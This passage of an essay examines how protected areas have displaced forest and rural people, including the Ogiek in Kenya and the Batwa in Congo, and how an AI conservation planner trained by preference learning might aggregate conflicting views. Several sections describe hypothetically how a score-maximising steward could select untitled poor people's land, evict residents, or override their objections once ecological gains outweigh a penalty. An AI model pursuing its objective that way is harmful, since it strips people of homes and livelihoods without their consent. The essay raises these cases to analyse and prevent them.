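Unlike a river, which needs guardians to speak for it, people who live in a forest can speak for themselves, but governments have often moved them out to create parks without listening to them. An AI steward scored on species saved or area protected could do the same without anyone intending it, because displacing a village would not lower its score.

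### How many people have parks displaced?

The American journalist Mark Dowie, a critic of the large conservation charities, popularised the term "conservation refugees" in 2005. GRAIN (2006), which campaigns for small farmers, says these people leave their land involuntarily, whether officials force them out or use gentler methods that they may call "voluntary resettlement". *Conservation Refugees*, a hostile review of Dowie's later book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, calls him "something of a doyen of the global anticonservation movement".

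The evidence on how many people conservation has displaced is poor. *Eviction for Conservation* (Brockington and Igoe, 2006) collected 246 reports covering 184 of the world's more than 100,000 protected areas. Of the 220 reports on particular places, 105 said little more than that people had to leave, and only 55 looked in detail at how they lived afterwards. Brockington and Igoe read only work in English and knew southern and eastern Africa best, so their sample is weighted towards both. They found many cases in Africa, South and South-East Asia and North America but few in South America, where the law or its enforcement may have been more tolerant. They reject both the view that researchers have already compiled a massive catalogue of abuses and the view that there is little evidence of harm.

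Most of the parks in these reports date from before 1980, but 213 of the 246 reports appeared after 1990. Historians wrote many of them after uncovering old evictions, which suggests that many other evictions remain unrecorded. However, about a quarter of the cases in the later reports involved removals after 1990, sometimes because a government had begun to enforce an old law.

Few of the reports give the number of people who had to leave. For Africa, the sociologist Charles Geisler's estimates run from 900,000 to 14.4 million. *Conservation, Human Rights, and Poverty Reduction* (Brockington, Igoe and Schmidt-Soltau, 2006) cites reports that nearly 4 million people in India faced eviction after a change in policy, but this is not a count of those who actually had to move.

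Some researchers doubt that parks do much harm to people living nearby. Mongabay's *Parks help people to the detriment of biodiversity, suggests study* (2008) describes research that found people moving towards park borders, which would be surprising if parks made them poorer. Lucas Joppa and colleagues disputed the finding a year later, reporting that populations near parks grew no faster than those in other rural areas. Even if the original finding is right, the people who move there to work in tourist lodges may not be the ones who lost their hunting grounds.

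Estimates of how many people parks have displaced in Central Africa differ widely. In 2006 Michael Cernea and Kai Schmidt-Soltau published an influential study of parks in six countries, based on Schmidt-Soltau's field data. He had estimated that more than 120,000 people had already been displaced and that another 170,000 would be. Curran, Sunderland and colleagues (2009) replied in *Are Central Africa’s Protected Areas Displacing Hundreds of Thousands of Rural Poor?* that the parks created in the region in the previous decade had not physically removed anyone. At Korup National Park in Cameroon, they counted 189 people who had moved, while Schmidt-Soltau had reported 1,465. Eight of the twelve critics worked for conservation organisations or a German aid agency, so they had an interest in the answer, but they also knew the sites. Schmidt-Soltau defended his data in *Is the Displacement of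 People from Parks only 'Purported'*.

This disagreement is partly about what "displacement" means. Curran and colleagues use it to mean that people lose their homes. Cernea also includes people who keep their homes but can no longer use the land that fed them. A park that evicted nobody but closed off the land that fed thousands of people would displace them only under Cernea's definition. Curran and colleagues accept that parks have some negative effects on people nearby and that there is too little data to measure them. Brockington and Igoe call eviction the most devastating harm that parks cause but not the most common, and they worry that it distracts attention from the others. A steward that recorded only evictions would therefore miss most of the people its plans hurt.

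### Guha's case against exporting wilderness

In his 1989 article "Radical American Environmentalism and Wilderness Preservation: A Third World Critique", the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha criticised the ideas behind many of these parks. He argued against deep ecology, a movement that values nature for its own sake and, in its American form, gave priority to preserving wilderness.

Guha argued that a policy that suits a rich, thinly populated country does harm in India, where farmers have lived in and around the forests for centuries. His main example was Project Tiger, a network of reserves that required whole villages to move. He said the pressure for it came from former hunters among the declining feudal elite and from international bodies such as the World Wildlife Fund and IUCN. Guha saw such reserves as a direct transfer of resources from the poor to the rich, because poor peasants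 lost land and firewood while richer people gained a place to see tigers.

He also thought that the main causes of environmental damage were militarisation and overconsumption by rich countries and urban elites, and that the choice between valuing people and valuing nature was irrelevant to both. An American could drive thousands of miles to admire a wilderness without questioning the economy that made the trip possible. The political scientist David Johns replied in 1990 that people who value nature for its own sake have good reason to oppose both overconsumption and militarism.

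Guha showed who suffered because of the tiger reserves, but he didn't show that tigers would have survived without the reserves. *Displacement and Relocation Redux* (McElwee, 2008) gives some support to his argument about causes. It uses evidence from Vietnam to argue that officials wrongly blame residents for threats to parks that come mainly from outside economic and political forces. McElwee also says that resettlement often takes valuable land from marginalised people and gives more power to local governments, state agencies and private developers.

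The idea of wilderness can reappear in an AI system's objective as a choice of baseline. If its builders define a healthy forest as one without people, every garden and footpath counts as damage, and the highest-scoring plan is to remove the people.

### The Ogiek in court

The Ogiek, a people who hunt and keep bees, live in Kenya's Mau Forest. In 2009 the government gave them 30 days to leave, saying it needed to protect the forest, which supplies water to much of the country. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights took the case to the African Court in 2012. In 2017 the court ruled that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights, including, according to Africa Legal, their rights to culture, religion, freedom from discrimination and communal ownership of their ancestral land.

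The court accepted that a government may limit property rights in the public interest, but only if the limit is necessary and proportionate. Kenya failed this test. The court found that other settlers and the government's own decisions to give away land and permit logging had caused most of the damage to the forest, so evicting the Ogiek would not have addressed the main cause. A steward that blamed a forest's decline entirely on the people living in it would make the same mistake.

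In 2022 the court ordered Kenya to pay 157.85 million shillings, about $1.2 million, and to take several other steps. Three years later it reviewed Kenya's progress in *African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025). *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority?* (Claridge, 2026) describes this as the court's first compliance decision.

| What the court ordered in 2022 | What it found in December 2025 |
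|---|---|
| Pay the compensation | Kenya had paid nothing |
| Map Ogiek land and grant collective title | Kenya had not complied and had no clear plan |
| Negotiate over land that others lease or occupy | Kenya had not begun to identify the leases |
| Recognise the Ogiek as an Indigenous people within a year | A census listed them separately, but they still lacked full rights |
| Consult them in accordance with their customs | Kenya had made some attempts, but they fell short |
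| Create a community fund within a year | The fund did not exist |
| Publish the judgments within six months | Kenya had not published them |

Kenya said it lacked money, had to balance the claims of other communities in the forest, and faced several Ogiek groups with different demands. Publishing a judgment costs little, so lack of money doesn't explain everything. The Ogiek had meanwhile started to map their boundaries, and ten of their communities had drawn up registers of members. Kenya's land commission suggested permits for beekeeping, medicinal plants and religious activities. These would let the Ogiek use the forest but, unlike title, would not let them decide what happens there.

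The evictions continued. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, reports that Kenya evicted about 600 Ogiek in 2020 and about 700 in 2023. According to the African Commission, armed guards burned houses and schools during the 2023 evictions. Witness Radio notes that Kenya has repeatedly justified evictions as conservation, although the forest has suffered significant harm since the evictions began.

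Kenya still had not carried out the main orders in 2026. allAfrica's *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each* (2026) reports that in August the president declared the matter settled after the government paid 2.6 billion shillings to people it had moved out of the forest. This payment appears to be separate from the Ogiek award and is about 16 times as large. The following month, the Ogiek Peoples’ Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE told the United Nations in their *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) that evictions and insecure tenure persisted. Sayagie's *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* reports that in November the treasury was still asking for comments on draft rules for managing the award. Obare's *Ogiek's fight for community land rights*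 reports that a different Ogiek community, at Chepkitale on Mount Elgon, won back its ancestral land in court.

In a similar case, the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo expelled several thousand Batwa in the 1970s from the forest that became Kahuzi-Biega National Park, a refuge for eastern lowland gorillas. In a decision published in 2024, the African Commission found that the state had violated their rights and called on it to return the land, pay compensation and apologise. The Commission, unlike the court, cannot issue binding judgments. Rebels captured the nearby city of Bukavu in February 2025, which left the government with little power to carry out the decision even if it wanted to.

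Some Batwa had already returned to the park in 2018. Fergus O'Leary Simpson and Sara Geenen, who studied the return, describe how some of them allied with more powerful groups to exploit the forest's timber and charcoal. Decades of exile and poverty, in a region full of armed groups, help explain why they did this, but returning land is still not guaranteed to benefit the gorillas.

### Do communities protect nature better?

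On average, conservation seems to work better when local people have more control. In 2021, Neil Dawson and colleagues reviewed 169 publications. Where local people controlled the project, 56% of the studies reported good results for both people and nature, compared with 16% where outsiders were in control. In a larger 2024 review of 648 studies, Dawson and colleagues placed communities' roles on a scale from exclusion to autonomy. Ecological results were significantly better where communities were equal partners or had the main control.

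These reviews count studies rather than hectares, and outsiders may tend to take charge in places that are already doing badly, which could bias the comparison. Research on deforestation handles this second problem better by comparing similar land. Jocelyne Sze and colleagues reported in 2022 that Indigenous lands across the tropics had about a fifth less deforestation than comparable unprotected land. In the Brazilian Amazon, Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi compared land just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories. Deforestation fell only in territories with full legal title, which suggests that the title made a difference.

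Campaigners, UN bodies and scientists have often gone far beyond this evidence by saying that Indigenous peoples protect 80% of the world's remaining biodiversity. In 2024 Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, a group that included Indigenous researchers, traced the claim through 348 documents, including 186 peer-reviewed articles, and found no evidence for it. Nobody could calculate such a figure, because scientists have not described or mapped most species. *Reversing the gaze on nature in an era of technological innovation*, by McDermott, Boyle and colleagues, cites the same group's better-supported estimate that Indigenous peoples own or manage at least 37% of land with little ecological disturbance. The 80% claim probably appears many times in the training data of language models, so a steward built on one may repeat it as fact.

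Strict protection sometimes works better. Christoph Nolte and colleagues found in 2013 that strict reserves in the Brazilian Amazon prevented more deforestation than reserves where people could use the forest, although Indigenous lands did particularly well where the pressure to clear was high. Martha Robbins and colleagues found that mountain gorilla groups in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa grew by about 4% a year when they had daily guards and veterinary care, while groups with only ordinary park protection shrank slightly.

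The builders of an AI steward should therefore be careful about justifying land rights by their conservation results. If the Ogiek may stay only because they look after the forest well, a satellite image showing new clearings becomes a reason to evict them. Most landowners can keep their land without proving that they are its best possible managers.

### Why a program would choose poor people's land

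The number of people at risk of displacement depends on how much more land is protected. Judith Schleicher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that protecting half of every ecological region would cover places where at least a billion people live. About 247 million of them already lived in protected areas, so the expansion would affect roughly 760 million more. Governments have agreed to protect 30%, not half, and protecting an area does not have to displace the people who live there. But the estimate shows that planners cannot count on finding enough uninhabited land.

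Suppose a steward ranks valleys by species saved per unit of cost. Two valleys each contain 10 unprotected species and 500 families. In the first, the families have title deeds, and buying their farms would cost 50. In the second, families have farmed for just as long, but the state legally owns the land, so the only recorded cost is 5 for a fence and some rangers. The first valley scores 0.2 and the second scores 2, ten times as high, because the families in the second have no title deeds.

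The families' presence can also increase the estimated benefit of protecting the valley. If the program's data include hunting and farming as threats, removing the people who hunt and farm appears to save more species. Poor residents without title then have a low cost and a high threat score, so their land looks like a bargain. CAPTAIN already treats people as both a disturbance and a cost.

Paying only for newly protected land makes this worse. McDermott and colleagues note that many conservation schemes require "additionality", meaning they reward new measures over care that already exists. Much of that care is also missing from official records. Governments run more than half of the "other effective" conserved areas that count towards Target 3, while Indigenous peoples and local communities run less than 2%. If a community has looked after a forest for generations but never registered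 it, the forest will appear in a program's data as species-rich and apparently unprotected, and the community's good care will make it look more suitable for a new park.

### A price, a constraint or consent

Builders could try to prevent this by adding a penalty for displacement to the steward's objective. Suppose a valley plan scores 100 but displaces 200 people, and a ridge plan scores 70 and displaces nobody. With a penalty of 0.2 for each person displaced, the valley plan's score falls to 60, and the steward picks the ridge plan.

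Then a survey finds a rare orchid in the valley, which raises the plan's score from 100 to 120. After the same deduction of 40, the valley plan scores 80 and wins, so the residents lose their homes because of the discovery. A weight of 0.3 on displacement would prevent this, but the valley plan would win again if its advantage over the ridge before the deduction ever exceeded 60, and any finite weight has such a limit.

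If the builders instead add a constraint that forbids removing people against their will, the program rejects the valley plan before comparing scores, however many orchids the plan would protect. The owners can still calculate that the constraint lowers the best available score by 50 points after the survey, and they can look for other ways to protect the orchid.

Under a rule of prior consent, the program may consider a plan for the valley only if its residents have agreed to it. The rule covers more than removal. Suppose a third plan, which scores 95, lets the residents stay but bans grazing near the orchids. A constraint against removal would let the steward impose the ban. A consent rule would require someone to ask the residents first, and they might suggest a better place for a fence.

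| Rule | Result before the survey | Result after the survey | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.2 per person | Steward picks the ridge | Steward clears the valley | A large enough benefit outbids it |
| No removals | Steward rejects the valley plan | Steward still rejects it | Bans on farming or hunting can drive people out |
| Consent first | Steward waits for the residents' answer | Steward still waits | Officials can apply pressure or choose who answers |

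In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three kinds of legal rule. Under a liability rule, someone may take a thing if they pay a price set by an outsider. Under a property rule, they must pay a price the owner accepts. Under inalienability, even a willing owner may not sell. A price on displacement is a liability rule, and Kenya's payments to the Mau evictees resemble one. Requiring the residents' consent is a property rule. Banning all removals, even those the residents want, would make their homes inalienable and could trap people who would gladly accept a good offer. A constraint should therefore forbid only forced removals.

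The rule restricts the steward's own actions, which also matters because an objective that minimises total evictions could favour evicting 50 people to stop a logging company from evicting 500. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints" on what each of us may do, not a quantity to maximise, so they rule out such trades. Many people would find that too rigid if the numbers were large enough. A defender of the constraint can reply that the steward is certain to evict people if it acts, but often can only predict that the company will.

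A stronger objection is that most countries allow compulsory purchase for roads and railways, and it seems odd to give a gorilla reserve less power to take land. The African Court's test allows limits on property rights that are necessary and proportionate, which suggests a middle way. AI developers could allow exceptions to a constraint in such cases, but a court should decide when they apply, because a program that can declare its own exceptions treats the constraint as just a heavily weighted factor.

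The wording of a constraint matters as much as its strength. A steward that may not remove anyone could still forbid farming, hunting and gathering, and the residents would leave when they ran out of food, so the constraint has to protect access to land as well as homes. It also has to work where official land records are wrong. Kenya has classed the Mau as a public forest since 1954, so a rule that protected only registered owners would not have protected the Ogiek. The rule should cover anyone who lives on the land, uses it or has a claim to it, and should treat places with missing records as occupied until someone has checked in person.

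The rule should not depend on ethnicity either. Brockington, Igoe and Schmidt-Soltau warn conservationists against focusing only on Indigenous peoples, because other rural people lose land to parks too. In Brockington and Igoe's survey, 144 of the 246 reports did not specifically concern Indigenous groups.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that Indigenous peoples give or withhold before a project affects their land. It is free if nobody has threatened or bribed them, prior if they can still change the plan, and informed if they understand the plan's effects. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, no relocation may take place without it. For other projects, states must consult "in order to obtain" consent. Governments often take this to mean that they must ask for consent but may go ahead if it is refused.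 Indigenous organisations generally reply that consent means little if people cannot refuse.

The Ogiek case is also ambiguous about whether conservation projects require consent or only consultation. ESCR-Net says the court's orders included respect for free, prior and informed consent, but the order on conservation projects requires only that Kenya consult the Ogiek effectively. An AI steward programmed to consult them could record their objections and continue with its plan.

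Korup shows how hard it is to tell whether consent is free. Curran and colleagues say that the 189 people moved voluntarily in 2000, after years of meetings. They also report that officials had been calling resettlement inevitable since the early 1980s, and that the park's creation in 1986 removed the legal basis for the villages inside it. The village that moved was one of three that had hired a lawyer in 1987. Its people may have wanted the new site in the end, but a steward that recorded only their final answer would miss that by then they had no secure right to stay.

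It may also be unclear who can consent on a community's behalf. Kenya explained its delays by telling the court that the Ogiek had "different representatives, different views, different visions". The court replied that the way to deal with such differences was to involve the Ogiek fully. Governments can exploit disagreement by negotiating only with the most agreeable faction, or by waiting for a unanimity they would not require of a town council. Communities can also have real internal conflicts. The three groups that wrote to the UN in September say that insecure tenure undermines Ogiek women's participation in governance, so an agreement signed by male elders might bind women who had no say in it. Weighing the preferences of people who disagree is a separate problem, but a steward's owners can at least let each community choose its own way of deciding and record who took part.

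If people learn of a conservation project only when its fence is half built, the agency has already spent much of the money and will find it harder to accept a refusal. allAfrica's *The $2.68 Million Fence Vs. the Forest's People* (2026) reports a current dispute in Kenya, where the Keiyo community complained to the UN Development Programme in February about a conservation project on its ancestral land. The community alleges that construction was under way, with burial sites in its path, and that nobody had obtained its consent. The UN agency registered the complaint in March and began to review whether it was eligible for investigation, so these are still allegations.

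Software that updates its plan every day makes "prior" consent harder to define. A community might agree to a map on Monday and find on Friday that the program has moved the boundary. People would soon tire of weekly requests for consent, and might sign anything to make them stop. A better approach would be to seek consent for a range of actions, such as patrols and seasonal hunting limits, and require a new agreement for anything outside it. The agreement should also say how the community can withdraw and what the steward must then do.

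It is hard to inform residents when nobody can fully explain why a program chose a place. They don't need to understand a neural network, but they need to know what they would lose, who would enforce the rules, and which other sites scored nearly as well. In the valley, someone would have to tell them that the ridge was also possible. An agency that wants their signature has a reason to leave this out, so the community may need money for its own advisers.

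Requiring consent can lead to the loss of species. If the residents refuse every plan and the orchid grows nowhere else, it may die out. That loss would fall mainly on the orchid and on people elsewhere who value it, so the paternalistic argument some officials would make, that conservation is for the residents' own good, largely doesn't apply. The people elsewhere can offer the residents more, by paying for patrols, schools or a smaller reserve. If a refusal were only weighed against the benefit of conservation, they could stop negotiating once the benefit was large enough, but a consent rule requires them to continue.

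### Cameras, drones and the people they watch

An AI steward needs data, and the sensors used to count animals also record people. In *The Future of Conservation Lies in Justice-led Technology*, Longdon cites a 2018 survey in which more than 90% of respondents said their camera-trap projects had unintentionally captured images of people. Researchers call these images "human bycatch". They may show someone collecting firewood legally, or someone hunting because they have nothing else to eat.

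Trishant Simlai and Chris Sandbrook documented how drones and camera traps harmed women around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, where Simlai spent 14 months and interviewed about 270 people. Women there have a legal right to gather firewood and other products in the forest, and many also went there to escape difficult homes. Rangers flew drones over them to frighten them away. One camera trap photographed a woman relieving herself, and local men shared the picture on social media. To avoid attention, some women began to walk more quietly and stopped singing, although they had relied on the noise to keep from surprising tigers. This evidence comes from one reserve and cannot show how common such abuse is. The cameras were there to monitor wildlife, and a study of how accurately they identified tigers would not have revealed these harms.

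AI reduces the work of going through such images. Parris-Piper, Dressler and colleagues (2022), in *Automating violence?*, examine conservation technology on Palawan, an island in the Philippines. In the south of the island, Conservation International and the US aid agency supported the use of Wildlife Insights, a Google platform that sorts camera-trap pictures. In the north, the Chinese company Huawei took part in a project with Rainforest Connection. Parris-Piper and colleagues argue that these tools could help officials monitor and punish Indigenous people for using their own forests, while oil palm plantations and nickel mines expand around them. They do not claim to have shown that the technology caused this harm.

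Their argument about what the sensors miss matters for a steward, because a camera on a forest path detects a man with a machete but not the office where officials approve a mine. If the steward learns about threats mainly from such cameras, it will blame residents for more damage than they cause. McElwee made the same complaint about officials in Vietnam, and the African Court found this error in Kenya's argument against the Ogiek.

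Builders can reduce the danger by deleting images of people before anyone sees them, keeping the steward's data away from the police, and letting residents decide where the sensors go. Rangers also use images of people to catch armed poachers, so the residents and the agency would have to agree on exceptions to deletion. Longdon, who worked with a community beside a forest reserve in Ghana, recommends "dynamic consent" and deciding with local people where to place sensors.

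Communities can also run the monitoring themselves, as the Warddeken rangers do in Australia. Chebet's *Where the forest keeps the law* reports that the Ogiek of Mount Elgon are combining their older conservation practices with scientific monitoring and a written "Life Plan" for 80,000 acres of ancestral land. A steward could help them sort recordings or spot a decline. It would be following a plan the Ogiek wrote for their own land, and they could tell it to stop.

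## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

The Ogiek of Mount Elgon wrote one plan for their own land, but a steward that plans for a whole region has to deal with many communities, and with people in each who want different things. Preference learning, which trains a system on people's comparisons or comments, is one way to bring their views into the steward's objective. AI companies use one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots, and Silvestro's team has proposed using it in CAPTAIN.

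Silvestro and colleagues posted the proposal on 21 November 2025 and revised it on 24 August 2026. The first version, *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs* by Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli, added people's feedback to the planner's reward. The revision added a method for handling disagreement between groups. The proposal is still a design, with no field results.

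### How feedback would reach the planner

CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people would respond to it in workshops, citizens' juries or surveys, and the program would then train again on a reward that includes their responses. The cycle would repeat until it produced a plan that people found satisfactory. The combined reward has the form

R = R_env(s, a) + α × R_human(s, a, H)

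where s is the state of the ecosystem, a is the choice of land to protect or restore, and H is the feedback. The weight α, which is zero or more, sets how much people's preferences count against the ecological targets and costs in R_env.

Suppose a hill reserve scores 10 on the first term and 2 on the second, while a coastal one scores 7 and 6. The totals are 10 + 2α and 7 + 6α, so the hill reserve scores higher only if α is below 0.75. Silvestro and colleagues suggest trying many values of α to reveal the trade-off, but somebody still has to choose one. Whatever the value of α, a large enough ecological gain can outweigh the residents' objections, so this reward cannot replace a rule requiring their consent first.

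People could give feedback in three ways. The simplest is to look at two plans and pick one. The program turns these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two plans. If three quarters of people choose A, r_A is about 1.1 higher than r_B in the model, because exp(1.1) is about 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The program can then estimate scores for plans that nobody has seen.

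People can also mark places on a map, such as a hunting ground or a sacred site. The program spreads each mark over the surrounding land, where protection then earns a bonus or a penalty. This works better for a grave, which has an exact position, than for a hunting ground, which may move with the seasons. *Scaling up the global reef restoration activity* warns that planning systems that require fixed boundaries in space and time continue to exclude Indigenous peoples, and that some communities worry about having their knowledge written down. Silvestro and colleagues point out that their program is small enough to run offline, which would keep such data in the community. That reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't help people who would rather not mark the site at all.

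The third input is speech or writing. A language model converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that remarks with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program could easily misclassify a conditional statement, such as "We would accept the reserve if the patrols stopped", as plain support. Translation adds further errors. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), a study of Hawaiian educators' views on language models, notes that models trained mainly on dominant languages often miss the nuances of smaller languages.

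### What an average hides

A single set of Bradley-Terry scores cannot distinguish people who are unsure from people who disagree with each other. In one hypothetical town, everybody is unsure and picks plan A over plan B three times in four. In another, three quarters of the people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Both towns produce the same proportions and so the same scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard training treats conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared preference.

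Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how training one reward model on everyone's choices affects a minority. They had GPT-4 play two groups of people with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing at random. They also proved that the mismatch between the model and a group's preferences has a minimum size, which grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the unfairness comes from the learning objective itself, so corrections made after a system is in use address only its effects.

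In conservation, a minority of the local population may supply most of the preference data. If 20 hotel owners each compare 50 pairs of plans while 500 herders each compare one, the owners supply two thirds of the data. Silvestro and colleagues call this danger "elite capture", in which the most vocal, accessible or digitally literate people dominate what the program learns.

The choice of plans that people see can also change the result. With unlimited data and a score for each option that can be set independently, Bradley-Terry training ranks options as a Borda count does. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Suppose 60 people prefer a forest reserve to a coastal one and 40 prefer the coastal one, so the forest reserve wins. The program then adds a second coastal option that is almost identical to the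 first, but that everyone considers slightly worse. The forest reserve gets 60 × 2 = 120 points. The first coastal option gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 and wins, although nobody has changed their preference between the two original options.

This matters for CAPTAIN because the program itself would generate the maps that people compare. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives near-duplicates less weight, but its designers have to define how similar two options must be to count as near-duplicates. They also report that a reward model scoring options using a limited set of features can rank one option below another even when everyone prefers the first.

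### Three plans and three rules

To counter elite capture, Silvestro and colleagues first consider equity weights, which multiply the scores of vulnerable or historically displaced groups. They conclude that this may not be enough, because a weighted average is still an average and can favour a compromise that satisfies nobody. They therefore adopt MaxMin, the rule that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for language models. It finds the lowest score that any group gives each plan and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest:

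choose the plan π with the largest value of min(R₁(π), R₂(π), …)

where Rᵢ is the reward learned from group i alone.

Suppose three groups of equal size each rate three plans from 0 to 10. One group, the herders, has an equity weight of 2 because the government once evicted them from the hills. The other two groups each have a weight of 1.

| Plan | Farmers | Fishers | Herders | Average | Weighted average | Lowest score |
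|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill reserve | 9 | 9 | 1 | **6.33** | 5.00 | 1 |
| Valley reserve | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.00 | **6.75** | 3 |
| Scattered reserves | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.33 | 5.25 | **5** |

The plain average favours the hill reserve, which would close the herders' pastures again. The weighted average favours the valley reserve, which scores (3 + 6 + 2 × 9) / 4 = 6.75 but would disadvantage the farmers. MaxMin picks the scattered reserves, which no group likes much but every group can probably accept.

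MaxMin did well in its original tests, in which Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare trained models' answers with those of the starting model. In one pair of groups, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin model's answers 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward from data with a ten-to-one majority scored 55% and 45%. But in a smaller experiment of theirs, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Preferences about land can be incompatible, as when some people want a hillside kept as open pasture and others want it made a reserve without livestock.

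### Problems with MaxMin

MaxMin ranks plans only by the score of the worst-served group. A fourth plan that scored 10, 10 and 4.9 would lose to the scattered reserves by a tenth of a point, even though two groups would be far happier with it. Group size has no effect, so ten landowners who count as a group have as much power as a village of thousands. Silvestro and colleagues mention extractive industries among the interests that may compete for an area. If a mining company counted as a group and gave 0 to every plan that closed its mine, MaxMin would never choose one of those plans when another plan had a lowest score above 0.

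Groups can also gain by lying about their scores. In the example, the farmers can report 0 for both the valley reserve and the scattered reserves. The hill reserve then wins because its lowest score is 1 and the other plans' lowest scores are 0, so the farmers get a plan they rate at 9 instead of one they rate at 5. The herders can get the valley reserve in the same way. If both groups lie, all three plans have a lowest score of 0 and the rule can't choose between them.

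Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin is not strategyproof, which means that a group can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. They also proved that, with k people, any fully strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver at most 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best policy could. Their own method combines people's estimated preferences by taking medians, which makes honest reporting nearly optimal under some extra assumptions.

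*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows why a median is harder to manipulate than an average. If three people's honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5, and the first person can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6. But in the valley example the medians are 9, 6 and 5, so the hill reserve is selected and the herders' rating of 1 makes no difference. A rule that stops one group from gaining by exaggerating can also leave out a group with a genuine grievance. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a compromise that gives groups influence in line with their share of the population and limits how much they can gain by lying. This would restrain the mining company but give less protection to a small community of herders.

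Even if everyone is honest, MaxMin needs scores that are comparable across groups, and pairwise choices do not provide them. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all the herders' scores changes none of the predicted choices. But the herders' scores would then be 6, 14 and 10, the three plans' lowest scores from any group would be 6, 3 and 5, and MaxMin would choose the hill reserve instead. Builders can rescale each group's scores to run from 0 to 10, but then a family's loss of its pasture may count the same as a tourist's loss of a view.

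Halpern and colleagues report a related problem with collecting only one comparison per person. Builders cannot tell from the answers whether a population hardly cares or is split evenly between two passionate camps. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell the difference. Collecting a second comparison takes little extra effort, but builders still have to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's.

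The result also depends on how officials group people. If they combine the farmers and herders as "land users" and average their scores, the lowest scores become 5, 6 and 5, and the valley reserve wins. Splitting a group can have the same effect. Suppose the fishers' 6 for the scattered reserves is an average of 10 from boat owners and 2 from women who gather shellfish on foot, while both give the valley reserve a 6. If officials count the two separately, the lowest score for the scattered reserves falls to 2, and the valley reserve wins with 3.

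Silvestro and colleagues would identify the groups beforehand by "stakeholder mapping", so whoever draws up the list has great influence. Chakraborty and colleagues' program instead sorts people by the choices they make. This avoids an official list, but the builders choose the number of groups in advance, and a small community could disappear into a larger one.

Small groups also supply little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority needed to make up about 20% of the population before MaxMin served it roughly as well as the majority. MaxMin gives a small group's score great influence, but the program may have estimated that score badly. Their method improves the estimates by using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common. A steward's owners could also collect more comparisons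 from the smaller groups.

Other rules would also require judgement. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner. The people affected should therefore agree on the rule, the list of groups and the scale before they see how the plans score. Silvestro and colleagues also suggest that the program could return several acceptable plans for people to debate. Using MaxMin to shortlist plans seems safer than using it to make the final choice, because the herders could explain in the debate why they gave the hill reserve a 1.

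### People far away and people not yet born

The loss of a species may matter to people on other continents and in later centuries, who will not be at the workshop. Conitzer and colleagues treat everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, and say that those who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children and animals, may need others to represent them. In CAPTAIN, distant and future people would have influence mainly through R_env, which reflects international targets.

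Giving distant people their own scores would raise the question of how much their numbers should count. Suppose a reserve gives 0.01 units of satisfaction to each of 10 million people abroad and takes 10 units from each of 2,000 residents. The gains add up to 100,000 and the losses to 20,000, so a plain sum approves the reserve. MaxMin rejects it, and would do so however many people abroad gained. Neither rule seems right in every case, because the sum lets many people with a mild interest take away someone's living, while MaxMin gives those people's gains no weight.

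Payment can avoid this choice, as it can when residents refuse consent. Silvestro and colleagues expect communities to want something in return for restrictions, such as tourism revenue, health care, security or stronger property rights. The size of the offer shows how strongly the distant public cares, although this gives rich countries more say than poor ones.

Future people cannot show their preferences by paying for things or comparing maps, and those preferences will depend partly on what the AI steward does. Children who grow up beside a plantation may be content without the forest it replaced, so a steward that maximised their predicted satisfaction would have little reason to keep the forest. It would be better to protect their ability to choose by limiting irreversible losses than to guess what they will like.

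Some governments have tried to represent future people in their decisions. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who advises public bodies. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and these groups gave more weight to long-term projects than groups that represented the present. Both methods depend on living people's guesses about what future people will want, but they at least make someone responsible for considering it.

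### Language models as simulated stakeholders

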